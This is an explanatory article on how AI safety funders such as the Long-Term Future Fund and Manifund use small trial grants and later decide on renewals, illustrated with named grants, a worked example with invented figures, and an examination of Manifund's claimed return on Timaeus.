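# Trial grants in AI safety funding: small first grants, renewed or enlarged on progress

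## What a trial grant is and who gives them

In October 2023 Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding, paid $7,200 for five weeks of research by Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Joel Becker made the decision alone, using a budget Manifund had provided for grants of Becker's choosing. Becker wanted Long to spend the five weeks on research instead of looking for a job.

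Outside the AI companies, AI safety (research and policy work meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI) depends heavily on donors, and small first grants like Long's are a common way into the field. A *trial grant* is a small or short first grant that a funder makes partly to learn whether the recipient merits more. If the same funder later pays for the work to continue, the second grant is a *renewal*. *Follow-on funding* is any later money for the work, whether from the same funder or a new one. When the recipient is an individual, the money is often a *stipend*, which pays their living costs while they work but doesn't make them an employee.

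Many small grants are not trials. In April 2026 Ryan Kidd, who also holds a Manifund budget, gave $502 for someone to travel from China to a conference. The cost of the trip set the size of the grant, and there was nothing to renew afterwards. Manifund's public ledger, *Where regrantors give*, lists many such grants.

Grants for retraining come closer to trial grants. They pay a person to study until someone will hire them, so the expected next step is a job rather than a second grant. But the two kinds of grant overlap. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the obvious place to ask for a small grant in this field, reported that usually more than two-thirds of each cohort at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, applied to it for money. Those who succeeded could do useful research while building the track record that later funders want to see.

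A grant can also be small because the funder has little money. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, unsure of its income, put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its funding bar, the quality an application must reach to get money. A short grant from a fund in that position may reflect its finances rather than its opinion of the recipient.

Long's grant is a mixed case. It worked as a trial, although nobody on the proposal page called it one. Becker already considered Long one of the world's leading experts on the subject and gave no sign of wanting to test him, but the research programme was untested and did not yet have even a strategy document. Another donor, Anton Makiievskyi, wrote under the proposal that he would gladly help pay for an extension if the first five weeks looked promising to Long.

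### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF made grants from 2017 to 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money). Donors paid into a common pool, and fund managers chose the recipients. Most managers did this for three to ten hours a week alongside another job. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that this was partly deliberate, because the LTFF wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it funded. The managers also changed often. *April 2023*, a payout report (Bergal, 2023), lists four permanent managers and five guests.

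Up to 2020, the fund ran three rounds a year, with about fifty applications in each. In 2021 it began to take applications at any time. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported this change along with 18 grants worth $982,469. The change quickly increased the number of grants. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported 34 grantees between August and December, equal to the number of grants the fund had made in all of 2020.

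| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M | about $35,000 |
| 2017 to 2026 | – | over 820 | just under $35M | about $42,000 |

The number of grants rose almost eightfold while the average size barely changed, so the LTFF grew by making many more small grants. Nearly a third of all the grants EA Funds counts over the LTFF's lifetime were made in that one year. Decisions also got slower.

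Some grants were much larger than the averages. Bergal's report includes $316,000 for MATS, then called SERI MATS, and $200,000 to support three people for four months.

LTFF fund managers habitually started with small grants and looked again later, but the fund's published reports and guidance describe no formal scheme in which passing a first stage unlocks a second. Applicants could not count on being funded this way. When EA Funds opened rolling applications, it invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more, for purposes including student scholarships, career exploration, entrepreneurial projects and buying academics out of their teaching. The fund's totals don't show how many of its 820 grants were trials.

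### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund gives budgets to individual people in the field, called regrantors, instead of having a panel of managers work through a shared queue. Manifund (2025) announced budgets of $100,000 or more per regrantor for that year's programme, for seed grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Regrantors can decide alone and can approach people who never applied. Urgent grants can reach the recipient's bank account in under a week. Manifund would ideally like each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month on the programme. It is less keen on grants to organisations that have already raised $1 million, since larger funders should know about those.

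The public page for Long's grant shows how little process a trial grant can involve. Long set out two goals in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*: a strategy document and more time on empirical projects. Becker estimated that media requests and job hunting were taking about 20 hours of Long's week. Over five weeks that came to 100 hours, which Becker rounded up to 120 and priced at $60 an hour. Becker's reservations included that Long did not strictly need the money and that the subject was far outside Becker's expertise. Becker also disclosed a conflict of interest, since the two had been housemates for a couple of months earlier that year, which was how Becker came across the opportunity.

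By 2023, a single fund manager evaluated most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), with the chair as a second reviewer. Manifund's solo decisions are therefore less distinctive than it suggests when it presents them as an escape from committee review. The two funders differ more clearly in who initiates a grant and how much the public can see. Publicity helps recipients who need something to show the next funder, but the LTFF pointed out that it is a poor fit for people whose circumstances are private. The LTFF could make anonymous grants with no public report. It also noted that a proposal on Manifund might never be evaluated by anyone with a budget.

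By mid-2026 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's ledger. In the latest cycle, from spring 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000 each. Roughly three-quarters of those grants were for $10,000 or less.

Trials are hard to identify even in a ledger this detailed. Becker paid AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, $20,000 in July 2025, $20,000 in two parts in October and $32,000 in December, which at least left time to judge the work between payments. Gavin Leech paid a film project $12,000 and then $85,000, both in August 2025, and is unlikely to have learned much from the first payment before making the second. Some regrants also come after a project has already raised substantial funding. Manifund counts $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour,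 among its successes, but acknowledges that other funders had already given $2 million.

Manifund treats its regrantors in much the same way. Its basic plan for 2026 is to give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each and top up those who make exciting grants. If it can raise $5 million, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

### Why larger funders rarely made grants this small

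Most of the money in AI safety philanthropy has come from institutions that seldom make grants of only a few thousand dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund wrote in 2024 that most major funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. It said the typical AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions. According to Manifund, the grantmaker Longview rarely considers anything under $200,000.

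Established funders rarely make small grants, mostly because the work of making a grant does not shrink in proportion to the sum. Somebody has to read the application, check the applicant and send the money whether the grant is for $7,000 or $700,000. Giving away $2 million takes four grants of $500,000, or about 278 the size of Long's. EA Funds says that established funders work at a scale where evaluating small grants, or replying within weeks, is rarely practical. Some funders also want a track record before they will consider an applicant, which rules out the people trial grants are for.

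All three organisations were asking for donations when they described this gap, so they had an incentive to make it look wide. It has narrowed. One reader responded to the LTFF's 2024 appeal by asking how its grants for early-career people compared with Open Philanthropy's, and Parikh writes in the closing post that other grantmakers have since built high-volume programmes for technical research and career transitions.

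### The closure of the LTFF and what replaced it

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that the LTFF was closing. Its replacement launched the same day, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), a reference page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

Parikh explained that the managers had other projects they thought more valuable, and that Parikh had tired of the legal and reputational complications that unusual grants caused for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These reasons had little to do with whether small grants work. But Parikh's first example was grants to individuals rather than organisations, which matters here because so many trial grants go to individuals. The new fund can still make such grants, and EA Funds is trying to reduce these complications. EA Funds dropped the old name because Parikh thought the LTFF's record belonged to particular people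 and that a new team should earn its own.

About $3.7 million remained. A quarter of it, about $0.9 million, went to start the new Transformative AI Fund. The other $2.8 million or so was for people who had already applied to the LTFF and for similar projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. According to Lightcone Commons, the LTFF's share of its first round was about $2 million, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the old managers to grant by their usual process.

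Like the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund lets anyone apply at any time, without an introduction. Grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's official page. According to the launch post, the fund will not make grants above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, and it expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. It has set a range for grant sizes but no fixed sequence from a first grant to a second. A project that outgrows the range will have to find follow-on funding elsewhere.

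The main change from the past is in staffing. Lowe Lundin runs the fund full-time and is hiring a full-time associate, in the hope of giving faster and more reliable answers. Parikh, who remains an adviser, doubts that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of a field, because they spend so little time working in it, but he accepts that dedicated staff help greatly with large numbers of small applications. For trial grants, handling applications quickly probably matters more than having deep views, since a person waiting on a few months' stipend needs an answer soon. The fund has no track record yet, and its first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists it as not yet evaluated. The same organisation's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* adds that Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing.

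Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 through Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations by 23 October 2026. Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants and published a report on them. Further rounds are planned about every three months.

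For anyone who cannot wait that long, the platform has direct grantors, who hold budgets much as Manifund's regrantors do and can pay out at once. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $60,000, $10,000 of that allocation goes back to the grantor's budget and the project receives the remaining $50,000. The early money is thus an advance on a later award for the recipient, while the grantor bears the risk. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget does not get the $10,000 back, though a funder may choose to cover part of the loss if the project came close to being funded. Lightcone Commons limited direct grants in the first round, but it eventually wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

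## Why funders start small

When explaining their trial grants, LTFF fund managers often gave more weight to what they might learn about a person than to the work the grant paid for.

### Testing people at long odds

Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked grant recipients whether living on grants offered any security. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose funders had so far renewed each grant well before it ran out, replied that winning a grant one year should be strong evidence that you can win one the next. Linch Zhang, who evaluated applications for the LTFF but was speaking personally, thought this was overstated for first grants. Zhang wrote that funders often pay for someone to "test their fit" for a new field, and that this is worth the cost on average even if the person has only a 20% chance of being amazing. At those odds, a funder should expect to turn down most requests for a second grant.

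Zhang gave no figures for the costs or benefits. Daniel Eth, another LTFF grantmaker, came closer to a calculation in the question-and-answer thread *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linch, calebp and colleagues. Eth considered a student or recent graduate of a leading university who asks for six to twelve months of funding, perhaps for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. For many such applicants, Eth wrote, the main benefit of a grant was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

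Eth put the cost of a researcher only just worth funding at about $100,000 a year. Eth guessed that a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much as that researcher, and that a hundred times as much was rare but conceivable. If researchers differ that widely, a funder can afford many disappointments for each success. Even so, Eth thought these speculative grants fell well below the LTFF's funding bar during the 2023 shortage.

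This is a form of *hits-based giving*, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, because a few successes may do enough good to justify funding them all. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* rates a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as highly as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

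But that reasoning supports large grants as much as small ones. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records, and it sometimes commits money for several years so that organisations can hire. A trial grant lets the funder stop early, which makes it easier to back people with no track record. Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in the fund's December 2020 question thread that it tended to set a higher bar for renewals because it knowingly backed projects that were likely to fail.

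### Giving employers something to judge

Gleave also thought these grants made up for employers' caution. Firing someone hurts morale, and internships and probation periods take a lot of supervisors' time, so employers often make no offer to someone who might be excellent but might also be a mistake. A period of funded independent work can "derisk the grantee", in Gleave's phrase, by giving them more work to show, so the trial can succeed even if the grant isn't renewed.

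In the thread, Linda Linsefors doubted that employers' caution was the main obstacle. Linsefors argued that AI safety organisations had too few openings, so failing to get an entry-level job was a weak sign that someone couldn't do the job. Gleave largely agreed, having seen AI doctoral programmes reject extremely talented people who would have got in a few years earlier. If jobs are that scarce, a better portfolio may change who gets them without adding many researchers to the field. Gleave still liked grants as a bridge for people likely to meet the hiring bar within a few years, but would rather help organisations grow than have a large share of the field work alone.

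The two also disagreed about how well people work on their own. Gleave thought that it was hard to do great work independently and that organisations offered huge advantages in structure and mentorship. Linsefors answered that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had managed without AI safety mentors. If Gleave is right, a solo grant is a harsh test of someone who wants a job, because some people who produce little alone would do well in a team.

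### Checking less at first

In March 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a doctorate. It was the smallest of the 21 grants in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, which totalled $875,150. It was probably the least confident of Oliver Habryka's recommendations in that round. The fund had already paid for an AI safety event that Lummis ran, and had heard good things about it. But Habryka did not know Lummis well and had not had time to look into the favourable reviews of Lummis's work. The small sum made Habryka more comfortable with a lighter check, especially since the grant seemed unlikely to have large negative consequences.

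A fund manager can spend fewer hours assessing an applicant when the sum is small, but the grant still needs the full legal checks. In the same round, the managers recommended $20,000 for another individual, and the Centre for Effective Altruism declined to approve it because the request did not meet the legal requirements for individual grants. A small sum also doesn't limit every kind of harm, since a clumsy public campaign could do far more damage than a few months of textbook study funded with the same amount.

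Limited staff time also kept the LTFF from making large first grants. Habryka said in the 2020 thread that the fund's process worked well for smaller projects, but that the managers could not evaluate a new organisation closely enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. Money was a constraint too, because funding three organisations at $500,000 each would have used almost the whole annual budget.

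Habryka put off a close evaluation of Tegan McCaslin's research when making a $30,000 grant to McCaslin, also in the 2019 round. McCaslin had recently left the research group AI Impacts and wanted to work independently on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka had read a little of McCaslin's research and found it promising, but said this was not the reason for the grant. Habryka reasoned that McCaslin had already earned trust in the field, and that helping such a person find a new position took fewer resources than finding a newcomer. The grant would also give McCaslin time to look for the right position without having to take whatever paid soonest. If McCaslin asked for more money in six months to continue solo research, Habryka would want to spend much more time reading the output and asking how McCaslin had chosen the questions. Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant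 writeups* lists a later grant of $40,000 to McCaslin.

By 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund routinely evaluated grantees' past work in detail when they asked for renewal. All grantees had to report how they had spent the money, but many grants were too small to be worth evaluating in detail afterwards. Waiting for a renewal request saved effort on grantees who moved on to something else, but it also meant the fund learned least about them, including any whose first grant had led to a good job. The exceptions were controversial or striking cases, which the fund looked at informally.

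### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, although the annual cost matches Eth's estimate. Suppose a year of research costs $100,000. A year of work is worth $300,000 to the funder if the researcher is strong and $20,000 if the researcher is weak. One applicant in five is strong, but nobody can tell in advance which ones are. The funder can either commit two years of funding upfront or fund six months, then another 18 months only for researchers whose work passes a review.

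In the first six months, a strong researcher produces $150,000 of value for $50,000, a gain of $100,000. A weak one produces $10,000 of value for the same money, a loss of $40,000. Over the next 18 months, the gain on a strong researcher is $300,000 and the loss on a weak one is $120,000.

| Plan | From the strong 20% | From the weak 80% | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years at once | 0.2 × $400k = $80k | 0.8 × −$160k = −$128k | −$48k |
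| Trial, perfect review | 0.2 × $400k = $80k | 0.8 × −$40k = −$32k | +$48k |
| Trial, review passes 70% of strong and 20% of weak | 0.2 × ($100k + 0.7 × $300k) = $62k | 0.8 × (−$40k − 0.2 × $120k) = −$51k | about +$11k |

The value of a trial depends on how well reviewers can tell strong researchers from weak ones after six months of work. With a perfect review, the trial turns an average loss of $48,000 into an average gain of $48,000, entirely by cutting the losses on weak researchers. Ordinary reviewing mistakes remove more than three-quarters of that gain. If the review passed 31% of weak researchers instead of 20%, almost none of the gain would remain, and a review that passed strong and weak researchers at the same rate would always lose money. Shortening the trial to three months halves its cost, but if reviewers then passed only 60% of strong researchers and 30% of weak ones, the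 average gain would drop to about $2,000.

With the imperfect review, the trial breaks even when about 17% of applicants are strong, so Zhang's 20% is just enough. If a strong researcher's year were worth $1 million, ten times its cost, about 4% would be enough. Once more than about 52% of applicants are strong, the funder does better by committing two years of funding at once, because the review turns away too many good people. This fits the practice of reserving trials for people with little track record.

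Experts in this field disagree about what counts as good work, so it is hard to say how accurate a real review would be. In the 2019 round Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka admired Turner's approach to research but thought this line of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. Other researchers whom Habryka trusted were excited about it, and without their support Habryka would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. Turner already had substantial results, whereas a beginner's first six months will usually give reviewers less to judge.

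The example also assumes that people work as well on six months' money as on two years'.

### The comparison with venture capital

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, also pay in instalments. In the 2020 thread, Habryka liked the idea of the LTFF specialising in "something like venture funding" while other funders took over the more established organisations. Karnofsky had made a similar comparison at an Open Philanthropy event (2017), describing a funder who makes ten bets and accepts that most will achieve nothing.

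Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 companies backed by venture capital. Agency costs are the losses that arise when the people spending the money have different aims from the investor and know more about what is going on. Gompers expected these costs to be higher when a company had few physical assets, when its value lay in future growth, and when its assets were of little use to anyone else. Consistent with this, investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market values relative to the accounting value of their assets. Investors gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding companies that had little chance of selling shares to the public.

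An individual researcher is an extreme case of what Gompers describes. The funder has no machinery to sell if the project fails, and most of the value lies in work the researcher has not yet done. On this reasoning, funders should pay researchers in short stages and check their progress often. But Gompers studied how investors behave, and investors have advantages that grantmakers lack.

Each round of investment puts a value on a company, so one with uncertain prospects can still attract investors by selling its shares at a lower price. A researcher can't offer a funder a larger share of the results in return for a grant, so a funder with doubts can only give less money or refuse.

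Investors also own part of what they fund, so the profit from one success can pay for many failures. A funder who discovers an excellent researcher, by contrast, gets no money back and may soon face a larger request. Coefficient Giving argues that a hits-based approach suits philanthropy even better than business because philanthropists don't need financial returns. That argument is easier to accept for a foundation with a large fortune than for the LTFF, which had to keep raising money from donors.

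A first grant is worth more when there is likely to be money to follow it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that start-ups first funded when capital was plentiful were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading and more patents. They concluded that plentiful capital makes experiments cheaper, which encourages investors to back companies that are more novel. When money is short, a funder making trial grants may find someone good and be unable to keep paying them. In the worked example with the imperfect review, if the funder can afford to continue only half of those who pass and nobody else funds the rest, the average gain of $11,000 becomes a loss of about $600. Gleave considered borrowing "demo days", where start-ups present themselves to investors, but wasn't sure there were enough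 potential funders to make them worthwhile.

Finally, companies face a market test, in which investors who have never met the founders eventually decide whether to buy the shares. AI safety research has no equivalent, so funders ask other researchers to judge the work. In the 2019 round, the LTFF gave three people $30,000 each for theoretical work and planned to rely on assessments by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that received $50,000 in the same round. Such assessors know the subject, but they belong to the same small field as the people they judge and have their own views about which approaches are promising.

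Funders could at least count how often their grants succeed. Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of this in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to get it done. Without such a count, a funder who believes that 20% of its applicants are strong can't tell whether the true figure is 5%. At 5%, the imperfect trial in the example would lose about $45,000 per person.

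## How funders decide on renewal or a larger grant

In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question thread, a reader said that few independent researchers seemed to get a second grant, and asked whether the others had a plan for when their money ran out. Adam Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the researcher had made strong progress and the managers still thought independent work was that person's best option.

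The second condition meant that the LTFF might turn down someone who had done good work but would now do better in a job. Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some other managers distrusted the incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent research, so an applicant's chances probably depended partly on who read the application.

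Gleave expected that most of the fund's grants would not be renewals, because many paid for a career change or a one-off project. Such a grant had achieved its purpose once the person found a position or finished the project.

The fund's willingness to back likely failures was one reason people who asked again faced a higher bar. The worked example in the previous section gives another reason. Its first six months lose the funder an average of $12,000 per person, and are worth funding only because they help the funder choose whom to support for the next 18 months. The funder usually learns less from a second grant, so the work itself has to justify the money. Very small first grants also got some leniency. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, guest manager Evan Hubinger explained that the bar was lower for requests of $2,491 and $3,273 because of their size, though size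 was not a large factor.

### How closely managers checked

The Long-Term Future Fund wanted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to assess the work of three theorists, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. Alex Zhu, then a fund manager, had recommended all three. Asking outsiders was a sensible precaution, particularly for Srinivasan, who had founded a software company with Zhu. Zhu left the fund early the next year. None of the three theorists appears in the lists of recipients for November 2019, September 2020, November 2020 and May 2021. They may have fallen short, found other money or never applied again.

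More often a fund manager reviewed the work, though how much they checked varied a lot. In 2021 Oliver Habryka recommended $80,000 for a group studying the structure of AI risk, co-led by David Manheim, whom the fund had supported in 2019. Habryka relied largely on his earlier good opinion of Manheim, since he had seen no evidence against it. He admitted that he found the plan vague. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report includes a $32,660 grant for a Cambridge summer programme that had not run since its previous grant because of the pandemic, so there was almost nothing new to judge.

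The AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research in small teams, received $25,000 from the fund in April 2019. Habryka wrote that he would want to engage more with the organisers before recommending a renewal. He recommended one in the following round, despite having little evidence about how the previous two camps had gone. By 2021 the LTFF was the camp's most reliable funder. When the camp asked for $85,000 that year, for what was at least its fourth grant, Habryka surveyed some past participants and spoke to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported large benefits and none reported substantial harm, although he still worried about the lack of mentoring. Successful alumni probably view the camp more favourably than other participants do, but this was far more checking than most individuals' renewals received.

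One grant from this period had a review planned from the start. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to spend a year researching ways to protect the health, safety and productivity of people working on long-term risks. A committee that included representatives of several funders thought this was a lot for an unproven project. It offered $53,000 immediately and another $53,000 if a progress report after six months was satisfactory, with the LTFF covering half of each payment. Unlike most LTFF grantees, Jacobson knew in advance when the decision would come and how much money depended on it.

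### Five people who received further grants

The table shows grants to five people in the fund's payout reports for April and November 2019, September 2020 and May 2021.

| Recipient | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000, then $40,000 | – | $80,401 |
| Robert Miles | $39,000 | $60,000 | – |
| Joe Collman | $10,000 | $25,000 | – |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
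| John Wentworth | $30,000 | – | $35,000 |

Habryka (2019) had planned to examine McCaslin's second grant more closely than her first. He relied on testimonials and early drafts, including a comparison of evolution with the training of AI systems that McCaslin planned to publish soon. In 2021 the comparison was still a draft. Daniel Eth, who wrote up her third grant, skimmed it and had already read her finished report on bird and primate brains. He thought she had chosen important and neglected questions, but that both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions.

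Eth supported the third grant mainly because of this output, though he had some doubt that working alone was the best option for McCaslin. He worried that independent researchers get little feedback and that others easily overlook their work, and he suggested that she post more of her work before it was finished. McCaslin met the first condition of Gleave's test and was a doubtful case on the second, but the fund still gave her twice as much as before.

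Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, had the clearest numbers. His YouTube videos averaged about 20,000 views when he received his first grant, and about five times that by the time of the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report. Habryka wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through the channel. But he was unsure how much attention a view represented, and thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that point would be harmful.

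The fund made Collman's first grant mostly because of referrals. It paid for a project on *debate*, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. Ten months later, Gleave had heard good things about the work, and Collman had begun collaborating with Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI. Gleave set a fairly high bar for independent research but thought Collman had shown that he could make progress alone. When he renewed the grant, Gleave was also thinking about how the support might end, and he hoped Collman would produce work he could show to employers or other funders.

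The managers' confidence in Turner grew while his grants stayed the same size. Habryka relied on other researchers' opinions for the first grant and was more open to Turner's approach by the second. He barely investigated the third because he had evaluated the first two so closely. Wentworth, who studies how minds and machines form abstract concepts, got the highest possible score from four of the six managers in 2021, but his grant was only $5,000 larger than in 2019. Hubinger wanted the fund to give researchers with Wentworth's record "a sort of tenure", supporting their work even when its managers did not find the current project exciting.

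The grants to McCaslin, Miles and Collman grew, while those to the other two stayed the same size or nearly so. The amounts seem to have depended more on what each person needed than on how impressed the managers were. Turner, for example, already had an income from teaching and wanted funding to take time away from teaching. The reports rarely give the number of months a grant covered, so some of the larger grants may have just lasted longer.

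### How often a first grant leads to a second

These five cases can't show the odds of renewal, because all five people got more money. Neither the LTFF nor Manifund appears to publish a renewal rate. To calculate one, a funder would need to count the people who asked for more money as well as those who received it.

The grant lists give only a lower limit on the number of renewals. Of the 21 recipients in April 2019, McCaslin, Miles, Turner and the AI Safety Camp received more money for the same work in at least one of the four later rounds mentioned above. The fund may have renewed others in the rounds between those. Manifund's ledger lists 146 grants for its latest cycle, but the same regrantor paid the same project again in a later month in only four cases. A renewal under a new project title would not show up as a renewal in the ledger, which also does not record refusals.

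In an outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 grants from late 2018 and early 2019, worth $803,650 in total. Eleven, including Miles's, had gone as well as expected or better, and six had fallen short or failed. There was too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Sempere had received $41,337 from the fund in November 2020, so he was not entirely independent, but he left out five further grants because of perceived conflicts of interest.

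Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder who reviews renewals by searching the web would make the same mistake. He also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. This is a good reason to trust a track record at renewal, and to expect worse results from first grants to people without one.

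### When the LTFF could not continue

The limits on staff and money that ruled out large first grants also stopped the LTFF from keeping up with fast-growing organisations. Paying a small part of a large budget didn't solve the problem. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate, while a $4 million project could easily take more than 60, even if the applicants wanted only $20,000 from the LTFF.

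Larger projects therefore needed another funder. Habryka was trying to get better at predicting which projects could win long-term support elsewhere, and to help them get it. The managers sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but Gleave acknowledged that they had no systematic way to find grantees more money. He was more hopeful than Habryka that the LTFF could make larger grants itself, perhaps by splitting its managers into two teams.

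The fund sometimes renewed a grant but warned the recipient not to count on another. In November 2019 it gave $20,000 to Roam Research, which made a note-taking tool popular with researchers. Habryka praised the product but said the fund did not plan to support Roam again, because the company was well suited to raising money elsewhere. Projects without obvious backers had more trouble raising money. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay.

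Renewals also depended on the LTFF's income. In May 2021 it expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and Hubinger did not think AI safety was very short of money. By 2023 money was so short that the fund was holding back grants that had met its standard. Someone who received a first grant in 2021 could make all the progress Gleave asked for and still have to wait, because the same quality of work no longer ranked high enough. A refusal in a year like 2023 is weak evidence against a researcher, though the next funder may not know that.

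### Manifund's early grants and later funders

Other funders paid for most of the later growth of the projects Manifund lists as its best regrants. For example, Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research, which Long called "absolutely clutch". A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, an organisation that studies whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. Eleos has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Longview, and it evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

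In July 2023 the regrantors Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch funded two projects in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, when it was still a game. With support from several funders, including the LTFF, it later became a set of open tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom, who had already worked independently for six months, received $25,000 for six more. With that money he released a widely used software library, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. A count of renewals would leave out Bloom's later job, though it is as much a success for the grant as Neuronpedia's later funding.

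Funders can also add money before there is any new work to judge. In 2024 Gavin Leech wanted between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his review of AI safety research. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, reports that two regrantors quickly gave $9,000, enough for the minimum version. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 after one of its staff saw Manifund's post about the project, and other donors gave $12,000. The first grant had made the proposal more visible without testing anything. The finished review got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. Leech never made the version he had planned for policymakers, and the surplus went towards the next edition.

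### The claim of a 53-fold return

Manifund's most ambitious claim is about Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Timaeus began as a six-month project to test whether this approach was worth pursuing. In August 2023, four regrantors gave it about $143,000. One of them, Hubinger, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, gave $455,000 later that year. Coefficient Giving made two larger grants in 2025, and its old grants page, under the name Open Philanthropy, lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses.

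In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which soon received $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) confirms the total and calls Resolution a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, but does not mention Timaeus.

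Manifund estimates what its regrant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a multiple of about 53. At that multiple, the $143,000 regrant would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

The result depends heavily on the 20% share credited to Timaeus. Manifund calls this conservative, since roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and a 50% share would raise the return to 133-fold. But if Timaeus is credited with 20% of only the guaranteed $108 million, the return falls to 36-fold and the regrant is worth slightly less than the whole regranting budget. The calculation also assumes that donors buy the same share of the organisation each year, but ignores how new investors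 dilute the stakes of earlier ones. If each year's donors bought 20%, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would cut the original 53-fold return to about 27-fold, or $3.9 million.

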